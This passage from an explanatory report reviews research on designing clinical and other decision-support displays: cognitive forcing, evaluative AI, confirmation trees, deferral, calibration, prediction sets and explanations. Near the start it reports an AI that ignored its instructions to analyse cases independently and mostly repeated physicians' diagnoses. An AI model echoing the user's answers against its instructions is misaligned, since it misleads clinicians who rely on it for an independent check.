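The order also affected the AI. The instructions told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 second-opinion cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where the AI had not seen a physician's answers, the figure was 3%. A model that repeats the physician's diagnoses has less to add, just as the forecasting models added less after seeing the market's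 forecast. Software could prevent this in the model's first answer by sending it the case alone and storing its answer before sending the physician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same influence in longer conversations, where a clinician may argue a model out of a wrong answer or a right one.

Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 seconds with the AI second. The second figure rose to 723 seconds after Everett and colleagues excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute or so seems reasonable for a difficult diagnosis. Showing the AI second also gives the hospital the record of unaided answers it needs to check its doctors' overrides.

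### Making people think before they accept

Asking people for their own answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains.

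Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forms of cognitive forcing. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of how confident the AI was. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose for themselves first. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table groups them.

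| Identifying the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so this gain should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. People had also become more cautious about the AI's good suggestions. Both groups stayed well below the AI's own 75%, so the designs reduced blind acceptance without producing complementarity.

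Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also did best on the cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chooses software by user satisfaction may choose the one that leads staff to miss the most AI errors.

The benefit was uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effort. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The people who enjoy effort liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary display, while the others had no clear preference. The participants were not professionals and were paid $2.50 to judge photographs of meals, so they had weaker reasons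 to make an effort than a radiologist has.

The time lost to a delay depends on what people do during it. At 100 X-rays a day, 30-second waits total 50 minutes. None of that time is lost if the radiologist would have spent it examining the image anyway, so requiring a first answer is a better use of the wait than showing a blank screen.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

A third approach withholds the program's answer. Most explanations support a conclusion the program has already reached, and people may find them convincing even when the conclusion is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions first without a language model and then with its answer. When the model was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if they judged that none of its cited sources supported it, and 77%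 of the time if at least one did. But when the model was wrong and they had been right, the share who kept their own answer was 92% without a supporting source and 35% with one. The physicians decided for themselves which sources counted as supporting, so some of the difference may reflect how persuaded they already were.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The program may help rule out unlikely options, but it does not have to recommend an answer. The person picks a hypothesis, such as pneumonia, and asks for the evidence for and against it, then does the same for other hypotheses.

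One way to measure that evidence is the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If a fever is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, its weight is 0.69. A clear chest X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 0.33, so its weight is −1.11. The weights add up to −0.42, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.66 and lowers a starting probability of 30% to 22%. Adding the weights double counts any evidence that the findings share.

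Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison of this approach with the usual one. They asked 302 online participants to say how likely it was that each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price level.

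| Display | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with evidence | 0.290 | 74% | 18% | 17.9 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.295 | 54% | 41% | 18.6 |
| Evidence for and against every price | 0.267 | 53% | 24% | 18.1 |

Showing the evidence on all three prices produced the best forecasts and took no extra time. People in the middle group had evidence but did not know which price it supported, and many ignored it.

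These results depend on the model being wrong half the time. Compared with the group that saw predictions, the third group agreed with the model about 21 percentage points less often when it was wrong and about 7 points less often when it was right. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had picked the right price, those two changes would cancel out for a model that is right about 76% of the time. If the model were more accurate and people behaved the same way, the ordinary display would lead to more right answers. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show augmentation, let alone complementarity.

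Showing people evidence can mislead them as easily as giving them a verdict. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the price was high.

In a later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain word puzzles and asked whether a certain theme linked some of the words. An AI that was right 70% of the time gave some participants a recommendation and others only evidence to explore. Accuracy was about the same with a recommendation, with evidence or with no help. Participants who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

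The difference was in how much evidence people wanted before saying a theme was present, which psychologists call the criterion. It is 0 for someone with no leaning, positive for someone reluctant to say yes, and negative for someone inclined to say yes. Every design that included a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI, while evidence alone barely changed it. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias and warn that a forensic analyst might accept a match on weaker evidence without any fall in average accuracy. But their participants began with a very high criterion, about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that helps depends on whether it is worse to miss a theme or to report one that isn't there.

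Professionals may not have time to explore evidence. Because evaluative AI takes more mental effort than a recommendation, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it for important decisions where the expert has time to weigh options. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a simpler version for emergencies. They asked 35 clinicians to decide whether badly injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display organised the patient's information as it came in, and in others it also gave a recommendation at the end. A quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

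Compared with no AI, the odds of a right decision were 1.26 times as high with the information alone, which could be due to chance, and 1.80 times as high with the recommendation added (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Clinicians took no longer with either display. The recommendation may have helped less than these figures suggest, because clinicians had often answered before it appeared. Among final answers given that early, 64% were right on the cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% on the cases with information alone. The study did not score the simulated AI on its own, so the gain is augmentation, meaning that clinicians did better with AI than without it. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the trial does not settle whether an emergency team needs the recommendation.

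### Systems that question or argue

A program can also respond to the person's reasons. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a system for judging applications to graduate school. The user first states how much each feature, such as the applicant's grades, should raise or lower the chance of admission. The AI then shows its own figures, and the two discuss the features where they differ. A language model handles the conversation, but a separate prediction model supplies the figures and the evidence.

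The AI can change its mind by a fixed formula:

new AI figure = [(1 − u) × AI's figure + s × user's figure] / (1 − u + s)

Here u is the AI's uncertainty and s is the strength of the user's argument. Suppose the AI gives an applicant's grades +13 points and the user gives them −5. If u is 0.4 and s is 0.6, the AI weights the two figures equally and moves to +4. This makes the discussion feel more like one between colleagues, but it brings back the problem in Everett and colleagues' trial, since an AI that moves towards the user gives the user less to learn from.

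An experiment tested this system with 153 people who had been admitted to American graduate programmes. Of these, 48 used the system (the discussion group), 51 gave a first answer and then saw the AI's prediction with an ordinary explanation (the explanation group), and 54 worked alone. Each person judged four difficult applications, two of which the AI got wrong. The discussion group was right 59.8% of the time and the explanation group 52.4%. The discussion group followed the AI's wrong predictions 47% of the time, compared with 65% for the explanation group, and the two groups rejected its correct predictions about equally often.

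The discussion group was more accurate than the AI, which was right half the time, but the group's advantage over people who worked alone was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish complementarity. As in the house-price experiment, the benefit would shrink with a better AI, because there would be fewer errors for people to discover through discussion. During their conversations, 15 of the 48 participants noticed a serious fault in the prediction model, which favoured American applicants over Asian ones.

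The median decision took 236 seconds with discussion and 33 seconds with the ordinary explanation. At that rate, discussing 100 decisions would take about five and a half hours longer and produce about seven more right answers, or roughly 45 extra minutes for each additional right answer. That may be reasonable for admissions, where an error can change someone's career. Discussing every case on a radiologist's list is not feasible, but a system could save discussion for cases where the first answers differ.

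Other systems only ask questions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when the AI framed its feedback as a question than when it explained the flaw. A question leaves the person to work out the answer, so it may do less to replace their own judgement. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people talk with an AI for seven minutes before discussing a policy in groups of three. The AI asks what they know, what they are assuming and how an opponent would reason. These questions have no right answer, so the design can't be scored for accuracy as a diagnosis can.

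An AI can also deliberately argue the opposing side. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that people assigned to play devil's advocate often argue weakly for positions they don't hold, which makes an AI a natural substitute. It also reports that an AI devil's advocate led groups to examine risk predictions more carefully and improved their decisions under some conditions. But an AI that objects to everything will also object to right answers, so its value depends on whether people can tell its good objections from its bad ones, the same skill they lacked when the AI simply gave advice.

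### Separate judgements combined by a rule

The designs so far all end with a person deciding what to do with the AI's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* removes that step. A person and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, also working independently, decides.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways:

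- The first person and the machine are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, but the machine and the second person are right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

In total, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than the machine alone. A majority vote of three such people would be right 78.4% of the time. The tree also needs less labour. It calls in the second person for only 38% of cases, so it uses an average of 1.38 people per case, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that stops once two people agree.

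The result matches the machine's answer unless both people contradict it. The tree therefore beats the machine only if the people are right more than half the time when they both contradict it. In this example, that is true if the machine is right less than 84.5% of the time. If people tend to make the same mistakes, they will more often agree on a wrong answer, and this limit will be lower.

Tests of the tree used existing records of human and machine judgements about skin cancer, fake videos, repeat arrests and world events, and applied the rule to every possible pair of people. The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people on all six data sets, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. On photographs of skin taken with a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, the gain was 10.4 points. But the tree did not achieve complementarity, because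 the machine alone did better on all six data sets, even where it was only slightly better than a single person. In five of the six, people's answers resembled one another's more than they resembled the machine's.

The two forecasting data sets are a limited test. The researchers turned every probability above 50% into "yes" and every one below into "no", so a forecast of 51% counted the same as one of 99%. The human forecasters were online recruits, not superforecasters. On 422 ForecastBench questions, the tree beat the majority vote by 4.5 points, but averaging the probabilities might have done better than either.

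A hospital may care more about whether the tree beats the usual practice of showing the doctor the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten data sets with over 41,000 human judgements. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The next table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with the first person.

| When the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Person who saw the AI's advice ended up right | Second person in the tree was right |
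|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who had already given an answer mostly kept it, whether or not it was right. The second person had no answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI twice as often. They also sided with a wrong AI more often, because people tend to get the same cases wrong as AI does. The tree gained about 8 right answers per 100 cases from the first row and lost about 4 from the second. If the AI had been wrong in most disagreements, the tree would have lost more right answers than it gained.

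On the data sets where people advised by the AI already did better than the AI alone, the tree raised accuracy further and so achieved complementarity. Where the advised people did worse than the AI, the tree only narrowed the gap. It did badly when people had little skill to contribute. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, so the second person's judgement was close to chance, and three versions of advice with explanations beat the tree on that task.

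The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, fewer than in ordinary double reading but still extra work for a clinic that now uses one doctor. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior staff. When the least accurate third of people had one of the most accurate as tiebreaker, accuracy was 17 points higher than when they were shown the AI's advice. With another weak performer as tiebreaker, it was 1 point lower.

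Another useful setting in the tree is the machine's threshold. If the machine labels every case positive, a patient is cleared only when both people call the case negative, which suits screening for a dangerous disease. If it labels every case negative, a patient is treated only when both people call the case positive. Settings in between trade missed cases against false alarms. But all these results come from recombining old answers. In a working clinic, the second doctor would know that every case they received was disputed, and might judge differently.

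### Dividing the cases

If a rule can combine two answers, it can also decide whose answer to ask for. Agarwal and colleagues found that assigning each X-ray to the radiologist or the AI often worked better than having them read it together. A system that learns to defer estimates the assignment from past cases. It sends a case to a person when

person's expected loss + cost of the person's time < AI's expected loss

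Both expected losses depend on the features of the case, so the system needs records in which the person and the AI judged the same cases. Suppose a hospital has such a record for 1,000 X-rays and groups them by the AI's score:

| AI's score | X-rays | AI's errors | Doctor's errors | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 600 | 6 | 30 | AI |
| 10% to 60% | 300 | 90 | 60 | doctor |
| Above 60% | 100 | 10 | 15 | AI |

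The AI alone makes 106 errors and the doctor alone makes 105. Giving the middle group to the doctor and the rest to the AI leaves 76 errors, and the doctor reads only 300 X-rays. This is complementarity even though the doctor and the AI never discuss a case.

Developers can go further and train the AI for this division of work, since there is little point in improving it on cases it will hand over. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Their method focused the model's ability on the cases that pathologists find hardest, and the model also learned when to ask a pathologist.

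The weak point is recognising which questions to send to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on most of its data sets, the questions only the AI got right far outnumbered those only people got right. A rule that can't identify the questions only people get right will lose accuracy by sending questions to them. In some tasks, the errors followed a pattern that a rule could use. For example, people were better at noticing social manipulation, and the AI was better at detecting technical threats.

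Overall accuracy is a poor guide to who should receive the difficult cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared Google's Gemini and groups of three people without AI help as partners for a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The people were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of eight data sets they correctly answered more of the questions Sonnet got wrong than Gemini did. The study also tested a rule that needs no training and sends each question to whichever side is more consistent, measured by how often three people, or five runs of the model, give the same answer. This rule fails when one side is consistently wrong, as with the skewed evidence about the house.

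A system that divides cases between doctors and AI also stops collecting the data it needs. Once the AI alone handles every X-ray with a score below 10%, the hospital no longer learns how doctors would have read them. It can keep collecting this data by also sending doctors a small random sample of those X-rays, without telling them which X-rays are in the sample.

Sweden has tested a cautious way of dividing work between radiologists and AI in routine care. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's scores and, on higher-scoring images, its marks on suspicious areas.

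With the AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and 1.5% of women had a false alarm, compared with 1.4%. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings. More detections are not always a benefit, since screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which come to light between screenings after a clear result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's preset standard for showing that the new arrangement was not worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

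Among the designs here, this one has the strongest evidence from real patients, and it saves professional time. The trial compared radiologists using the AI with radiologists working without it, so it shows augmentation. No group had the AI read mammograms alone, and a radiologist still looked at every image. The trial also can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. A hospital that wanted to leave the lowest-scoring mammograms entirely to the AI would need a further trial in which no radiologist reads them.

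## Showing a machine's probability so that it can be questioned

A doctor who has formed an opinion of an X-ray can compare it with a program's estimate only if the screen shows that estimate in enough detail. "40% chance of pneumonia, from the image alone" shows the doctor the program's probability and that the program did not use the patient's history, both of which are missing from "No pneumonia."

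### What an alert leaves out

Many hospital programs calculate a risk but show nothing until it crosses a threshold. Suppose a program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sends an alert when the risk is above 50%. A nurse gets the same alert for a patient with a risk of 51% and a patient with a risk of 99%. The nurse knows that both patients' hearts began racing just after an asthma treatment, which the program does not take into account. Suppose this fact has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for sepsis, and that 75% of alerts are correct.

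| What the nurse sees | First patient, after allowing for the treatment | Second patient, after allowing for the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The probability | 51% falls to 9% | 99% falls to 91% |
| Only the alert | 75% falls to 23% | 75% falls to 23% |

If treatment starts at 30%, a nurse who sees the probabilities treats only the second patient. A nurse who sees only the alerts treats neither, although the second patient almost certainly has sepsis. Both nurses reason correctly, but the alert removes the information that distinguishes the two patients. A program needs a threshold to decide when to interrupt someone, but the message can still include the probability.

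The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the record software in many American hospitals, is a real system of this kind. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sends an alert above a threshold that the hospital chooses. Earlier research on the first version, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites, found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. For each of four health systems, they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

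| Health system | Score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but at these thresholds it still missed 40% of cases and raised about three to seven false alarms for each true alarm. A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two sites, so a nurse who moves to another site can't assume a score means the same thing there.

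*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score is not a probability. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while the model ran silently, without the version's optional tuning to local patients. Counting each stay once, Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of the patients who scored 25 or more had sepsis, or about six false alarms for each real one. But staff receive alerts hour by hour. When the researchers checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alarms for each real one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

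Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours so that staff are interrupted less, but muting doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began.

### When a calibrated number misleads

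Replacing the alert with a calibrated probability solves only part of the problem. Suppose a program gives 100 patients a 40% chance of pneumonia and another 100 a 60% chance, and that exactly 40 and 60 of them have it. A doctor has also judged each patient without the program:

| Program | Doctor's own view | Patients | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | unlikely | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| 40% | likely | 40 | 28 (70%) |
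| 60% | unlikely | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| 60% | likely | 60 | 24 (40%) |

This could happen if old scars on the lung alarm both the doctor and the program, while the program also detects faint infections that the doctor overlooks. When both are worried, the cause is often a scar. To be right as often as possible, the doctor should treat the middle two groups but not the last one, which is the right decision for 148 of the 200 patients. But few doctors would treat a patient when the program says 40% and not treat a similar patient when it says 60%. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as their own confidence or the program's rises can be right about 136 patients at most.

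Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, argue that this is one reason why people struggle to use an AI's confidence. They call the missing property alignment, and have described a stricter kind of calibration, human-aligned calibration, that provides it. Let h be the person's confidence that the event will happen and b the machine's. Perfect alignment requires that

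P(event | h, b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

If either the person or the machine becomes more confident and the other becomes no less confident, the event must not become less likely. The table breaks this rule, because the chance of pneumonia falls from 70% to 40% when the machine's probability rises and the doctor's view stays at "likely". If the rule holds, the best policy is to set one threshold for the machine's probability at each level of the person's own confidence, and to act when the probability is above it.

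A developer can fix the table by recalibrating the program separately for each opinion the doctor might hold. When the doctor thinks pneumonia unlikely, the program's 40% becomes 20% and its 60% becomes 90%. When the doctor thinks it likely, the 40% becomes 70% and the 60% becomes 40%. The screen can show these numbers only if the doctor has already recorded an opinion, which is another reason to ask for one before revealing the program's answer.

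Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested alignment on 703 people with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability and could revise their guess. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

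That comparison changes people's evidence as well as its fit with the AI, so the cards may explain some of the gap. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with the AI's numbers recalibrated to people's confidence. Its participants made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. The recalibration had removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more thorough one might help more.

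Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a person who makes T decisions and sees the outcome of each. The person has H levels of confidence, and the machine has B. Without alignment, the person may have to learn the right decision for every combination, and the total loss from learning can grow with √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps the loss to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many values the machine displays. In data from two experiments, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment did better than one that did not, as long as alignment held approximately. Because the learners were algorithms, these results show how hard the task is but not how quickly a doctor would learn it.

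### Prediction sets

Some programs show a short list of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. The usual method is conformal prediction, which makes lists that contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%.

The developer takes past cases that the program did not train on and records, for each, 1 minus the score the program gave the right answer. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these numbers. If the cutoff is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.15. If the program gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.25, bronchitis 0.12 and a blood clot 0.08, the doctor sees pneumonia and heart failure. The lists are longer when the program is uncertain. The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated, provided that new patients resemble the past ones.

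Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that the 90% is an average over many patients and many possible sets of past cases, and does not apply to an individual patient. For example, if the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of younger patients and 75% of older ones, and three-quarters of patients are younger, the program meets its 90% target exactly. The list also doesn't show which of its diagnoses is more likely, so doctors have to decide for themselves how to use it.

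How close a hospital's actual rate comes to 90% also depends on the number of past cases. The difference is typically about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and more than 6 with 19. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that because the guarantee formally holds for any number of cases, it may encourage clinicians to rely on too few.

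Evidence that lists help people comes mostly from image recognition. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed forcing people to choose from the list, but tested this only in simulations.

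Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then tested it on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgements about distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. People alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier behind the lists 84.8%. In the strict version, participants had to pick from the list, while in the lenient version they could choose "Other" and name something else. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive list setting. In the lenient version, they more often got the answer wrong when it was on the list than got it right when it was not.

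A short list makes the choice easier, but when it omits the right answer, anyone who must choose from it will be wrong. Developers can look for the length that gives the best accuracy. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a game in which 1,600 people fought a spreading wildfire and an AI limited which burning tiles they could choose. At the best setting, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and just over 2% higher than the AI alone. This is complementarity, although most of the improvement over people playing alone came from the AI.

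De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that conformal lists are not always the most helpful. In their example, three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses the second with the third but often confuses each of them with the first. The expert is right 49% of the time when choosing among all three, but 60% of the time when the list omits the first and most likely answer.

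One method builds lists around the mistakes a person tends to make. On the most distorted photographs, it raised accuracy to 87.4%, compared with 86.0% for the best conformal lists, 79.2% for the classifier alone and 60.3% for people alone. But the users of the lists were simulated with the same model of human error that the method uses, so real people may gain less.

In medicine, the 60% list would be alarming because it leaves out the most likely diagnosis, so every patient who has that condition would get the wrong diagnosis. It also keeps the doctor from asking why the program left it out. The photograph experiments are limited in a related way, because participants saw only the image and had no outside knowledge, such as knowing that an old operation explains a shadow. Their results support strict lists when the person can add only a second look. A doctor who knows the patient's history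 needs a way to choose a diagnosis outside the list.

People also dislike having no choice. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), participants whose options an AI had narrowed to one decided faster and better than those left with two, four or six. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those left with two or six.

### Percentages, frequencies, words and ranges

Little of the research on how people read probabilities involves an AI. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) pooled experiments in which people had to combine a base rate with the accuracy of a test. About 4% of answers were right when the problem used percentages, and about 24% were right when it used natural frequencies, such as "50 of the 999 healthy patients also test positive".

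A program that displays the probability of pneumonia has already done the calculation, so frequencies help less with the arithmetic. They are still useful because a frequency has to refer to a group. If the program displays "Of 100 emergency patients here with a score like this, 40 had pneumonia" instead of "40%", a doctor can see which group the number comes from and object that the patient came from a different ward.

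Words are the weakest format for anyone who has to combine the estimate with other evidence. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, asked people in 24 countries what terms such as "very likely" meant in climate reports. Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and adding the numerical range beside the words brought the estimates nearer to the intended meaning. If a program displays "likely" for a 90% probability and a doctor reads it as 60%, the doctor loses most of the program's evidence, because the odds are 1.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. A screen that uses words should print the number beside them.

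Designers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that showing them will reduce trust. In experiments with 5,780 people, *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) found that a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The figures were public statistics such as unemployment, so the result may not apply to a diagnosis.

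A range around a probability helps doctors decide how much to adjust it when they know something else about the patient. If a doctor has no other information, a 40% probability of pneumonia justifies the same treatment whether it is based on 4 cases out of 10 or 4,000 out of 10,000. But a doctor with reason to think that this patient is unusual should adjust the figure based on 10 cases more. The screen has to show what the range covers, because uncertainty about how often such patients have pneumonia is different from the fact that some have it and some don't.

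### Confidence stated by language models

A percentage from a language model looks the same on the screen as one from a classifier, but it is harder to correct. Hullman and colleagues point out that a classifier's raw scores are not reliable probabilities either. The last step of the calculation makes them add up to 1 but does not make them match real frequencies. However, a classifier is a fixed formula that gives the same image the same score, so a hospital can use past outcomes to correct its scores.

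The probability a language model gives can change with the prompt, so a correction learned from one version and one prompt may fail with another. Byun and Wilder note that the models also change constantly. The developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked don't solve this problem.

Even with a stable set-up, relabelling can't help if a model gives 90% for nearly every diagnosis. Like Anna, the doctor who gave every patient 30%, it barely separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Until a hospital has a record of outcomes for its own model and prompt, its screen should label the percentage as the model's unchecked statement, so that staff don't mistake it for a tested score.

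### What explanations do

In experiments, explanations have often made a program more persuasive without helping people question it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

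*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test, in which some of the AI models were deliberately given hidden biases. One model, for example, treated an age of 80 or more as a sign of pneumonia. In the study, 457 American clinicians read written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The models' explanations were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that influenced them most.

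| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. A heat map shows the areas that influenced the program's estimate, and the clinician has to infer from them that the program is using the patient's age. A line of text on the screen stating that age raised the estimate would have been much easier to challenge.

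Later systems let clinicians explore the AI's explanation. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested one with nine senior and seven junior clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly, but their accuracy did not. Senior clinicians used the interactive features to check the AI's reasoning more than juniors did, so such tools may protect junior clinicians less. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

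### What the screen should disclose

Clinicians can only notice a fault like the age bias if they know what the program used and how it has performed. Four facts would give them a starting point. The examples are for an invented pneumonia program that shows 40%:

| Disclosure | Example on the screen | Objection it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | This X-ray and the patient's age | The history points to another cause |
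| Inputs missing | No earlier X-ray on file | The shadow was there two years ago |
| Population checked | Adults in emergency departments, 30% with pneumonia | This patient is from a clinic where pneumonia is rarer |
| Local error record | 28 of the last 100 patients here with a score near 40% had pneumonia | 40% is probably too high |

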